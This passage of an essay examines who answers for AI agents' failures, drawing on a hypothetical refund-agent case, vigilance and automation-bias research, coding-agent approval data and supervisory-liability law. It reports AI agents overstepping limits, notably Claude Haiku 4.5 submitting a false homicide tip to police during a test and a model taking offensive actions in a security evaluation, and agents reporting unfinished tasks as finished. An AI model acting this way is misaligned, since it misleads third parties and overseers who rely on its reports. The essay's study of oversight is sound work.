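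The result suggests an unwelcome incentive to keep instructions vague, although causal responsibility is not the same as blame. An owner who writes detailed instructions may look more responsible for a failure than one who tells the agent only to "handle refunds". An inquiry should count the vague instruction against the second owner.

### Several people answering for one harm

Baum and colleagues assign responsibility for a failure according to where it arose. If the principal wrote a careless agenda or skipped her inspections, she can be blamed in the ordinary way. If she did her part and the system could not carry out the agenda, the developer has to answer for the failure. Both may have to answer for the same harm and, as with the two lifeguards, neither's share shrinks because the other is also responsible.

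AIhub describes the opposite problem, an "accountability vacuum" in which AI systems act faster than anyone can intervene and existing law doesn't fit their failures. Both descriptions can be true, because many people may owe an explanation while no institution makes any of them give one. Baum and colleagues treat the order in which people should answer as a manageable governance question, and they leave compensation aside.

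The more serious gap is that their account covers only one person supervising one or more agents. They exclude deployments where several people share the oversight or where the principal is an institution, so the account doesn't cover the retailer or most other companies. It also doesn't cover the hardest part of the refund case to settle, where an executive approved the agent, someone else signed the contract and a third person checked the decisions.

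Each of these people can still answer for their own choices. But the account rests on the assumption that the person who answers for the agenda wrote most of it, and Baum and colleagues concede that an employer's policies may determine part of what she can write. If a manager set the number of daily checks and the owner copied it into the agenda, the manager should have to defend the number.

### Moral luck and the illusion of control

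Two research leaders might write identical agendas with equal care. One of them gets the request from the collaborator who writes for a newspaper, the agent turns it down, and a friendship suffers. The other never gets such a request. Philosophers use the term "moral luck" for cases like this, where people's moral standing seems to depend on events they did not control. Under the proposal, luck enters through whether the agenda happened to anticipate the cases that came up, rather than through whether the agent happened to act well on one occasion.

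Baum and colleagues reply that both leaders are equally answerable for what their agents do. Bad luck affects what the first leader can say when she answers for it, but it doesn't turn a reasonable omission into a fault, because she can offer an excuse. They add that anyone who takes on a role accepts some luck with it.

This is right in principle, but people mostly demand answers after something has gone wrong, so a leader whose agenda was just as incomplete but who was lucky will never have to explain it. To treat both leaders alike, an organisation would have to examine agendas before any harm occurred.

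The other objection is that the framework may create an illusion of control. An organisation can produce an agenda, a schedule of inspections and a file of revisions, all of which look like oversight, without changing anything the agent does. Baum and colleagues accept that their framework cannot prevent this, but they argue that it makes the pretence easier to spot, because a real agenda contains reasons and a real inspection looks for patterns across many actions. The principal also stays answerable however complete the paperwork is.

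The first two signs are useful. The retailer's 49 signed records contain neither reasons nor patterns, so anyone who applied this standard would have suspected them early. The third could hurt the wrong person. If managers give someone a fixed agenda and inspections they have no time to do, "answerable regardless" may suit those managers well. Baum and colleagues would reply that such a person does not really occupy the role, and investigators ought to look into that before they look into the refunds.

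### When the people and the system change

The cycle of writing, inspecting and revising works best when the same person does it each time and the agent changes only when that person changes it, but neither condition is likely to hold over several months.

If the owner leaves, the next owner inherits the agenda but perhaps not the reasons behind it, and could delete a limit that looks pointless. Strict answerability also becomes harder to apply, because it assumes that the owner had a chance to take precautions. The new owner has had no such chance at first, and the old owner can no longer change anything. A fair division would have the old owner answer for the set-up they left behind, and the new owner for whatever they kept after a reasonable time to examine it. If nobody arranged a handover, their manager should answer for that.

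The vendor may update the model, which weakens the evidence that everyone was relying on. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (Lasser-Chere, Akidau and Millstone, 2026) accepts past performance as a legitimate guide to how software will behave. It objects to treating past performance as evidence of character, which would let people predict an agent's behaviour in unfamiliar conditions as they might predict a trusted colleague's. The refund agent's two good months were evidence about how the old model handled ordinary requests. From week 9, a new owner who heard that the agent had "never caused trouble" would have been hearing about the old model, not the one in use.

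The agent's memory can alter the set-up even when the model stays the same. At Andon Market, Luna's attendance policy dropped out of its memory, and the agent stopped applying it, though nobody had repealed it. New memories can also add a rule, as when a refund agent stores an exception it made for one angry customer and starts treating it as policy. An owner who inspects only the written agenda would miss either change.

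Harm can also surface late. A student who lost supervision in the autumn may not fail until the summer. According to *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (2026), the effects of agents can build up over weeks or months while audits of single interactions fail to detect them. By the time somebody complains, the agenda may have gone through several versions and two owners.

In the extreme case, people keep relying on an agent after its owner has gone. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes a hypothetical community that gets used to letting a particular AI settle a certain kind of dispute. The custom could outlive the AI's owner, and the AI might work normally for years until it or the world around it changed. A company faces a smaller version of this problem when a department closes and its agent keeps running. Whoever answers for the set-up should therefore also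 decide when the agent stops if nobody takes it over.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

An incident in 2026 shows how a gap in the set-up can go unnoticed for weeks. On 18 July, Anthropic was running an automated test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carried them out. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police. Claude filled in the form and submitted it.

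The model wrote that it might have information and that it remembered seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave no description. It left the name and contact fields empty (Prokerala, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026), 81 days after the submission.

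Claude's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive. They did not rule out submitting forms, according to the company's account as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). In Baum and colleagues' terms, this looks like a failure of specification, because the list of prohibited actions omitted the harmful one.

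Nobody could reasonably have been expected to foresee a murder tip, but it was easy to foresee that random web pages would contain forms and that a model inventing tasks might fill them with invented information. A general instruction, such as never to tell outsiders anything untrue, would have covered tip lines, job applications and complaints without naming them. Claude might still have ignored it, but the failure would then have been in the model's training rather than its instructions. Anthropic would have been accountable in either case, because it both built and used the model.

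The incident also shows moral luck. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. The tip's impact was minimal because of the website's spam filter, not the test's design. The instructions would have been no worse if a detective had spent a week on the tip or questioned somebody because of it.

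The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". An inquiry would need to split that delay in two, using dated records because people usually can't separate the periods from memory. Whoever decided how closely to check the test runs should answer for the time before anyone at Anthropic noticed. Whoever handled the discovery should answer for any time between noticing and telling the police.

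Records also made it possible to reconstruct the incident. The police found the submission in the website's files, and Anthropic could still state what the model's instructions had and had not prohibited. Anthropic then turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably caught such behaviour. This matched the part of anticipatory oversight that involves inspecting results and revising limits, but it happened much later than the police wanted.

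### Records instead of the agent's own explanation

An agent's account of what it did can be incomplete, as Luna's would have been without the staff handbook, and after an update it may come from a newer model than the one that acted. Lasser-Chere and colleagues argue more generally that a person's description of an intention or expression of regret tells us something about their state of mind, but the same words from an agent are not reliable evidence of the same state. They reach this conclusion without taking a position on whether AI systems are conscious.

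Agents can also be wrong about plain facts. In Shapira and colleagues' study, agents reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. A deployer should therefore record, as events happen, the request, the model version, the instructions and policy in force, the tools the agent used, and the result. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* goes further and argues that only a system that produces such records continuously and acts on them in real time can interrupt harms that build up gradually.

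This is in some tension with Baum and colleagues, whose principal reads both the logs and the agent's justifications for its choices. A justification written at the time is better than one written two months later, because it comes from the model that made the choice, with the information it had then. But it may still not be the real reason for the choice.

The tracking condition suggests a way to check an agent's stated reasons. If the agent writes that it refused a refund because the customer applied 40 days after delivery, the retailer can rerun the request with the delivery date changed to ten days before the application. If the agent still refuses, the date was not the whole reason. After an incident in a cybersecurity evaluation, Anthropic similarly edited the transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. The model still took offensive actions, so a belief that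 it was in a simulation could not fully explain its behaviour.

This check works only while the old model is available. Vendors retire models, and a hosted agent may have no earlier version to go back to. A deployer that wants to investigate late complaints should get the vendor to keep old versions for an agreed period, or at least save the results of a standard set of tests on each version. Full logs contain customers' personal data, so somebody also has to decide who may read them and when to delete them.

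### Who answered for which weeks

Suppose the refund agent had two owners in turn. The first launched it and moved to another job at the end of week 12, when the second took over. The first would have been the owner when the agent made the 84 wrong decisions in weeks 10 to 12, and the second when it made the 112 in weeks 13 to 16.

Those numbers show when the errors happened, which is not enough to decide who should explain them. Four records would provide most of the missing information.

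| Record | What it should contain | What it would help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Who approved the agent, for what work, with which model, and until when | Whether anyone had approved the updated model |
| Version history | Dated changes to the model, instructions, policy and memory, and who was told | What changed before the errors began, and who knew |
| Handover | Open problems, recent tests, the owner's powers, and the date the role changed hands | What the second owner knew on taking over |
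| Inspection log | Which decisions someone checked, against what, for how long, and with what result | Whether the checks could have found the fault |

The first question is what the executive authorised. If the executive approved the agent only with the model that passed the original tests, that approval expired in week 9, and whoever let the agent continue should explain why. If the executive approved any model the vendor might supply, the executive should explain that choice, and neither owner would have to defend it.

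The version history would show whether the update was to blame. Somebody at the retailer might have reworded the refund policy in week 10, and the vendor could then reasonably object to its model being blamed. The history would also show who received notice of the update. If the vendor's email went to a purchasing address that nobody read, the first owner may have had no reason to test anything, and the person who chose that address would have to explain the choice.

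The handover matters most to the second owner. If the first owner wrote in the note that the vendor had updated the model in week 9 and nobody had tested it since, the second owner should have tested it promptly or asked for the agent to be paused. Running 300 past requests through the agent on the first day would very probably have exposed the fault before any of the 112 later errors. If the first owner wrote only that everything was fine, they should explain why they thought so. A person who has left the company may refuse to explain anything, so it is better to have them write down their reasons before they go.

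The handover should also record requests that managers turned down. If the first owner had asked for a day to test the new model and a manager had said no, the inquiry would then focus on the manager. Because these records affect who is held accountable, neither the owners nor their managers should be able to edit them later.

The inspection log would have to contain more than signatures. If it listed each decision with the customer's request and the relevant policy beside it, a reviewer could tell whether the owners had seen enough to recognise an error. The first owner checked 420 decisions in weeks 10 to 12, of which about four were probably wrong, and the second checked 560, of which five or six were probably wrong. If the second owner had opened all 560 and spent two minutes on each, nobody could fairly say they had signed without looking. They would still have missed five or six wrong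 refunds, and how much to blame them depends on how reliably anyone can spot rare errors in a month of routine checking.

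## Whether a person can keep watch over an AI for weeks

In the refund case, the owner signed the record every day but caught none of the about ten wrong decisions shown to them. Supporters of a named overseer can say that a careful person would have caught at least one. Critics reply that almost anyone who checks a long run of correct decisions will miss the rare wrong one. Psychologists have studied this kind of work since the 1940s, and most of their results support the critics, but some ways of arranging the job work much better than others.

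An owner can let an error through because of automation complacency, which is failing to check properly, or automation bias, which is checking but deferring to the machine. A complacent owner skims the day's last few refunds because the agent has been right for two months. An owner with automation bias reads the refund, sees that the customer applied ten days too late, and approves it anyway, assuming the agent had a reason. More time for the checks would help with complacency but might not reduce automation bias.

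### Experiments on watching machines

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines as a watch went on. The psychologist Norman Mackworth gave volunteers a simpler version of the job. For two hours they watched a pointer move round a blank dial, one step a second, and pressed a key whenever it jumped two steps, which it did 12 times every half hour. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half hour and more than a quarter in each half hour after that. Performance held up when people worked in half-hour spells with rests between, or when someone told them each time whether they had caught the jump. Nobody could have given the refund owner that feedback, because nobody knew which decisions were wrong.

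People do worse still when what they are looking for is rare. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. In 2007, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff found that people caught most such misses if they could go back and correct an answer, so part of the problem was a habit of answering "no" too quickly. The refund agent was also wrong one time in a hundred, and checking a refund takes more thought than spotting a tool in an image.

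Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, tested how well 40 people supervised an automated routine over four 30-minute sessions on a flight simulator. Participants steered and managed fuel by hand while the routine looked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine's reliability stayed constant, at either a high or a low level. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. Participants caught about a third of the routine's failures when its reliability was constant and about four-fifths when it varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

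Oddly, a routine that performed consistently poorly also made people complacent. People seem to become complacent when a machine always behaves the same way, as Uber's test car did on a route its safety driver had covered 72 times without incident.

In the same experiments, participants who had nothing to do except monitor caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was. The retailer's owner checked refunds alongside other work, the condition in which participants monitored worst. A dedicated reviewer might do better, though probably not for hours on end, because Mackworth's volunteers also had only one task.

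Being suspicious of a machine gives people surprisingly little protection from its errors. Skitka's *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students kept a marker on a moving target while responding to 100 events on gauges and a map. Half had an aid that told them when an event occurred and what to do. The aid failed to report six events, and the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions. The students followed an average of 3.92 of these, even though they knew that the aid was fallible and the gauges were always right.

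These students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%. They also did better overall with it, giving about 89 correct responses out of 100, compared with 84 for the students who worked alone. An organisation can therefore be right to adopt a system even if its staff become much worse at catching what the system misses.

Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) reviewed the existing research and concluded that complacency and automation bias both affect experts as well as novices. Complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and simple practice does not cure it. Automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, and training or instructions do not prevent it. Experiencing the machine's failures during training does seem to help with complacency. Elin Bahner and colleagues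 found in 2008 that people trained this way checked the machine's later advice more thoroughly, though not thoroughly enough to remove the risk. The EU AI Act's requirement that overseers stay aware of automation bias will probably achieve little unless overseers also get practice with real mistakes.

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why designers keep creating this job. They regard people as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can and leave people with the rest, which is largely watching for rare failures and taking over when one occurs. People are bad at the watching, and taking over requires skills that they no longer practise. It also makes little sense to rely on a person to check a machine's decisions if the designer chose the machine because it decides better or faster than a person. Parasuraman and Riley also complained in 1997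 that designers often leave the operator with a role that is merely a by-product of the automation. The refund owner's job fits that description, because the retailer bought an agent to make the decisions and left the owner to check 20 of them.

### Clinicians given wrong advice

A language model can give reasons and cite sources, unlike an engine monitor, which only gives a signal. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how cited sources affect a person judging an AI's answer. Forty-six dermatology physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 exam-style questions, first alone. They then saw an AI system's answer and its cited sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23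 correct ones.

In 48 cases the physician had been right and the AI was wrong, and the physician kept the right answer in 31 of them. Physicians resisted the AI's wrong answer in 23 of the 25 cases where no source seemed to support it, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to. These numbers are small, and Chanda and colleagues did not assign supportive citations at random, so a physician who was already wavering may have read the sources more generously. Still, these physicians had more protection than most overseers have, because they had just worked out the right answer themselves and had explicit instructions to assess the sources separately from the answer.

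Showing the owner the relevant policy beside each refund is sensible, but this result suggests a risk if the agent chooses which clause to show. A badly chosen clause may be more persuasive than none. The screen should take the policy from a source the agent doesn't control and show enough of it for the owner to notice when another clause applies.

Training does not reliably solve this problem either. NEJM Clinician summarised a trial in which 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour AI literacy course worked through six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned some physicians to receive suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% of participants consulted the chatbot, and those exposed to the errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may have helped somewhat, but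 it did not fully protect the physicians from the errors.

Overseers may also be poor judges of whether the AI is helping them. Among 185 medical students in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 65 became more accurate after using AI and 26 became less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed. They noticed its influence but did not reliably know whether it had made them more accurate. Surveying overseers about how useful they find an agent's explanations will therefore reveal little about whether they catch its errors.

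Pathologists did much better in a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and a pathologist harmfully adopted the error in only 12 of those. The pathologists examined the tissue themselves, which probably made a wrong prediction easier to reject. This suggests an overseer needs direct access to the evidence and enough skill to judge it without the AI. The refund owner could have had both, since a refund request and a returns policy are easier to read than a slide of lung tissue.

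Each of these clinicians was responsible for the case in front of them and had to make a decision about it. The refund owner reviewed decisions the agent had already made, many of them after the money had gone out, and it is easier to approve a finished decision without scrutiny than to make a bad one yourself.

### Developers who approve an agent's commands

Coding agents offer some of the best evidence on how people supervise AI agents at work. Anthropic's Claude Code writes software and runs commands on a developer's computer, and in manual mode it asks permission before acting. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

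That figure alone doesn't show that the users are careless, because most of the commands are probably safe. Anthropic therefore paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, in which a clearly dangerous command replaced one ordinary request in each session. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more requests.

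Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in showing that human reviewers do badly. The testers worked in an environment built for the study, where none of their own files were at risk. Each tester met only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked fastest. But the dangerous command was obvious, and the testers knew they were being evaluated. There is little reason to expect people to do better at catching a subtle error during routine work.

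Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for a whole job, compared with 3% of its individual requests. Some plan rejections will be about taste rather than safety, and a developer may reject a plan just to add something to it. Even so, people seem to engage more with a few substantial choices than with many small ones. This supports asking an owner to approve changes to the refund agent's rules rather than each refund.

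People who find approval requests tedious also turn them off. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without approval, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. An organisation that relies on approval checkpoints should find out whether its overseers can switch them off, and how many have.

As people gain experience with an AI agent, they seem to stop approving every step and instead step in when something looks wrong, rather than simply becoming inattentive. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic reported that new users let Claude Code act without individual approvals in about 20% of sessions, while the most experienced did so in more than 40%. The share of turns in which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Anthropic notes that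 part of the change may be due to setup, since the tool asks for approval by default and people take a while to configure it as they like.

This way of supervising depends on someone being at the screen and having a good idea of what the agent should be doing. A developer who has asked for a feature usually meets both conditions, at least for an afternoon. An owner who looks at 20 of 400 refunds once a day can't interrupt the other 380.

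A person who often overrides a machine may still not be reviewing its output carefully. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, partly because many of the alerts were irrelevant. An auditor who uses an override rate as evidence of careful review also needs to know how often the machine was right.

### Whether being accountable improves watching

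A supporter of named owners could accept all of this but reply that most of these participants had little at stake, and that someone who will have to explain a failure might watch more carefully.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested this idea in 2000 with a simulated flight task similar to the one in Skitka's NASA report, varying what participants had to answer for. Participants accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events that the aid failed to announce and followed fewer of its wrong instructions. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same benefit. By that standard, the retailer made the owner answer for the wrong thing, because a daily signature shows only that the checks took place. It could have made the owner answer for whether the 20 decisions were correct.

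A smaller experiment had a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more errors, except when they were accountable for their performance.

The effect is less clear among professionals. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated routes and made some of them accountable for their performance, but this made no significant difference to it. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors.

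One explanation is that pilots already answer for the safety of the aircraft, so the accountability a researcher creates in a simulator adds almost nothing. Another is that conscientious pilots both feel accountable and check their instruments, so the feeling may not be what improves the checking. Either way, an employer can't assume that a new job title will make someone feel accountable. Wilkins, in a thesis on the subject, found surprisingly little research on accountability in work with automated systems. Most of it covers single sessions, so nobody knows whether the students' improvement would last for seven weeks.

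Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 review of research on accountability distinguishes between having to justify how one reached a decision (process accountability) and being judged by how it turned out (outcome accountability). In the research they reviewed, process accountability tends to make people weigh evidence more evenly, while outcome accountability can make them defend a poor choice they have already made. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, nevertheless sees a need for more investigation into which kind produces better judgements.

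Fairness is another reason to judge owners on their process rather than on the outcome. They have at least some control over the process, but none over the agent's error rate or which decisions happen to fall in the sample. However, managers may define the process as filling in a form. Owners can't prepare by ticking boxes if they have to explain to a colleague two of the day's decisions, chosen after the checks are finished.

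Accountability may also make people too cautious. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, expect people in high-accountability settings to examine advice more critically and so give more weight to an algorithm's known imperfections. That would help when the algorithm is wrong, but a refund owner who fears blame for every payment might start overturning valid refunds, and counts of the agent's errors would not include the customers who lose money that way.

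How responsible people feel also depends on whether they had a real choice. In *Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), 274 people watched videos from a simulated delivery drone that got into difficulty on ten flights. On each flight, they had seven seconds to pick from six actions, but for some participants an AI system had greyed out all but four, two or one. Every action on the last flight led to a crash, so that everyone experienced a failure before answering questions about responsibility.

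Participants with only one selectable action felt less responsible than the others, but they decided faster and more accurately, because the AI always left the correct action available in the earlier flights. Participants who could choose among two, four or six actions did not differ significantly in how responsible they felt or how well they performed. So a choice between two actions was enough to preserve the feeling of responsibility.

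The AI in those earlier flights was never wrong, so the experiment can't show whether people with more choice would have caught mistakes. But it does help with the question of scapegoats, because a refund approver who may only click "approve", or who has to write to a director before clicking anything else, is in nearly the same position as the participants with one option. The approver may help the work go faster, but the company should not later treat their click as a judgement. Faas and colleagues warn that designers may be tempted to add pseudo-choices for this reason, leaving overseers with options that could not resolve the situation.

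### Errors that people see but do not report

Accountability can make oversight worse if it frightens people into silence. In the 1990s Amy Edmondson studied medication errors in eight hospital units and expected the better-led teams to make fewer, but they had more errors on record. A researcher who did not know the error figures then observed the units and found that staff discussed mistakes openly in those with high figures and feared punishment in the others. The most likely explanation is that the well-led teams reported more of their mistakes. The sample was small, and nobody could count the unreported errors.

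In 2001 Denmark introduced a system under which air traffic controllers reported incidents in confidence and, in most cases, without punishment. Naviair, which runs the country's air traffic control, received 980 reports in the first year, compared with 15 the year before. The law also made it an offence not to report, so protection from punishment can't explain the whole increase, but controllers had clearly known about hundreds of incidents that they had never reported.

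Suppose the owner of a retailer's refund agent notices a wrong decision in week 13, looks back, and finds three more that they signed off in week 11. They can't report the fault without also reporting their own mistakes. Each day they stay silent, they sign off again, which makes the eventual admission worse. If the retailer has made it known that the owner will be blamed for wrong refunds, it has given the only person who regularly looks at the agent's decisions a reason to hope the problem goes away.

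### How long the refund fault could last

The retailer could have checked all 400 decisions each day, but at three minutes each, long enough to read the customer's message and compare it with the policy, this would have taken 20 hours a day. That is 140 hours over a seven-day week, or full-time work for four people. They would have been doing the kind of job that Mackworth's volunteers did badly after half an hour.

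Twenty checks take one hour, and they are useful because they reveal when the agent has gone wrong, so that someone can fix it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this systemic oversight, in which people look at results over days or weeks and change the system. In real-time oversight, by contrast, someone corrects a single output before it does harm. How soon people find the first error matters most for systemic oversight.

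If 1% of decisions are wrong and the owner recognises every error, the chance of catching at least one in a day's 20 checks is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%. The first catch takes about 5.5 days on average, which is 1 divided by that chance. If the owner recognises only one error in ten, each check has a 0.1% chance of catching an error, the daily chance falls to about 2%, and the average wait rises to about 50 days. By then the agent would have made about 200 wrong decisions, close to the 196 it had made when the finance department noticed.

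The calculation assumes that the error rate stays at 1%, errors are scattered randomly among the decisions, the owner samples at random, and every error is equally easy to recognise. It also assumes that one catch is enough to make somebody act. If the owner recognises every error but reports only one in ten, action comes no sooner than if the owner recognised one in ten and reported them all.

The wait can be much longer than average. Even the owner who recognises every error has about a one in 20 chance of finding nothing for 15 days. The owner who recognises one in ten has the same chance of finding nothing for about 150 days.

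These figures help to interpret the 49 signatures. An owner who recognised every error would have had about one chance in 19,000 of getting through 980 random checks without reporting one. This owner almost certainly failed to recognise most of the errors on the screen, unless the sample was not random or the owner noticed errors without reporting them. But an owner who recognised one error in ten would have had a 38% chance of a clean record. At 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers caught the dangerous command, the chance would still have been about one in four. The comparison is loose because checking refunds is a different task from checking computer commands, but it suggests that a clean record over seven weeks is weak evidence that this owner was worse at the job than most people would be.

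The next table shows how other designs would change the average wait.

| Design | Time needed each day | Average wait if the reviewer recognises every error | Average wait if the reviewer recognises one in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 random checks | 1 hour | 5.5 days | 50 days |
| 40 random checks | 2 hours | 3 days | 25 days |
| 20 checks on cases where 5% are wrong | 1 hour | 1.6 days | 10 days |
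| All 400 decisions | 20 hours | 1 day | 3 days |

A reviewer who reads all 400 decisions but recognises only one error in ten takes as long to find the fault as one who reads 40 and recognises every error. Improving recognition is therefore usually an easier way to shorten that time than reading more decisions. If the owner who did 20 checks recognised half the errors instead of a tenth, the wait would fall from 50 days to about ten, with no extra checks.

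The experiments suggest some ways to help the owner keep watch. The retailer could set aside an hour in which the owner does nothing else, since competing tasks are a major reason people miss errors. It could also hide a known error in the sample every day, not just in a test before launch, and tell the owner afterwards whether they caught it. Errors would no longer be rare, and the owner would get the feedback that kept Mackworth's volunteers alert. The owner could also decide each request before seeing the agent's answer. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study did this and still abandoned some correct answers, so the software should record every disagreement, even if the owner then sides with the agent.

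Choosing cases where errors are more likely also shortens the wait. The owner might look first at requests close to the policy's time limit, or at those where a second AI system disagrees with the agent. This works only if the retailer has guessed correctly where the errors are, so some checks should stay random.

A second reviewer is slightly more useful checking different decisions than countersigning the same ones. If two people who each recognise one error in ten independently check the same 20 decisions, the average wait before either catches an error is about 27 days, compared with about 25 if they check 20 different decisions each. People may also take less care when they know a colleague is checking the same case, just as the students in Darley and Latané's study were slower to help when they thought others could hear the emergency.

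Some of the work doesn't need a person. An ordinary program can compare the delivery date with the application date for all 400 refunds, as well in week 16 as in week 1. If the agent's errors broke a simple rule like that, the program would almost certainly have caught an error on the first day. But it would not notice that the agent had been too harsh with a customer whose product was faulty.

Customers can notice a wrong refusal. Suppose that two of the four wrong decisions each day are refusals, and that one in ten of those customers complains straight away. The first complaint would arrive after about five days on average, roughly as long as an owner who recognised every error would take to catch one. But somebody has to check the complaint against the policy, and if the retailer has the same agent handle complaints, the customer may be refused again.

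## When the law holds supervisors personally liable

An employer can give someone an hour a day to check an AI system and then blame them for what they miss. Whether a court would also hold that person liable depends largely on rules that judges and legislators wrote for people who supervise other people. Supervisory liability makes supervisors personally liable for failing to prevent or correct harm done by those under them. Unlike vicarious liability, it usually depends on what the supervisor did or failed to do.

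Courts have hardly begun to apply these rules to people who oversee AI agents. The rules are still relevant because they are meant to hold supervisors liable for harms they could have prevented, without punishing those who merely had the title.

### Negligent supervision

Someone injured by an employee can sue for negligent supervision. In most US states, they have to show that a supervisor knew or should have known that the employee posed a particular danger, that the supervisor didn't take reasonable steps, and that this caused the injury. In *C.A. v. William S. Hart Union High School District* (2012), a student alleged that a school counsellor had sexually abused him. The California Supreme Court let him sue the school district on the theory that administrators knew or should have known that the counsellor was dangerous. It warned that such claims need evidence of the administrators' own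 negligence, and that most of the fault would usually lie with the abuser.

The defendant is usually the employer, as it was there. Suing a manager personally is harder. In *Canter v. Koehring* (1973), which followed a fatal crane accident, the Louisiana Supreme Court held that a manager is liable only if the employer owed the injured person a duty and delegated it to the manager, and the manager breached it through personal fault. General administrative responsibility is not enough. A manager who carefully delegated the task to a responsible subordinate is liable only if the manager knew or should have known that the subordinate was not doing it properly, and did nothing about it.

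Louisiana later barred most such suits between people who work for the same employer, but courts there still apply the test when a customer who slipped on a spill sues the shop's manager. A manager who didn't know about the spill and had no personal duty to look for it is usually not liable.

### Responsible corporate officers

US food and drug law goes much further, because it can hold executives criminally liable for violations they knew nothing about. Joseph Dotterweich ran a Buffalo company that repackaged manufacturers' drugs under its own label, and some of the drugs it shipped were mislabelled or below strength. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree about the company. In *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the Supreme Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four, although nobody had proved that he knew about the shipments. The majority reasoned that Congress had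 chosen to put the risk on people who could at least find out about conditions in their business, rather than on customers who could not protect themselves.

The decision left it unclear who counted as responsible, and the Court returned to that question in *United States v. Park* (1975). John Park was the president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 inspectors told him about unhygienic conditions in a Philadelphia warehouse, and in 1971 they found rodents in a Baltimore warehouse. Park asked the company's legal vice-president about Baltimore and was told that the local manager was dealing with it. In March 1972 inspectors found better conditions there but still saw signs of rodents. A jury convicted Park on five counts, and he was fined $50 on each.

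The Court held that the government must prove that the defendant's position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or promptly correct it, and that they failed to do so. Park could argue that he had been powerless to do either. A defendant who raises this defence must produce some evidence for it, and the government must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant did have the power.

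Park had relied on the same system after it failed in Philadelphia, which weakened his defense. He admitted at trial that the problems in Baltimore showed the system wasn't working perfectly. An executive with no earlier warning would have had a more sympathetic case but could still have been guilty under the majority's test. Three dissenting judges thought the jury should have had to find Park negligent before convicting him.

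The penalties can be much heavier than Park's. After a salmonella outbreak in 2010, Austin and Peter DeCoster, who ran the egg producer Quality Egg, pleaded guilty as responsible officers and were each sentenced to three months in prison. An appeals court upheld the sentences in 2016. Prosecutors did not have to prove that either man knew the eggs were contaminated.

So the doctrine does depend on power, but in the sense of the formal authority of a senior position. One can nearly always point to something an executive with authority over sanitation could have done to prevent a dirty warehouse, such as hiring more cleaners, so defendants have seldom succeeded by claiming to be powerless. The doctrine is also confined mostly to statutes that protect public health, safety and the environment, so nobody could use it against a shop executive over ordinary refunds.

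### Command responsibility

International criminal law gives more weight to whether a person had real power. Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes military commanders responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the crimes resulted from a failure to control those forces properly. The commander must have known, or in the circumstances should have known, that the forces were committing or about to commit crimes. The commander must also have failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures within their power to prevent or punish the crimes or refer them to the authorities.

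Civilian superiors have more protection. A prosecutor must show that they knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them, and that the crimes concerned activities under their effective responsibility and control.

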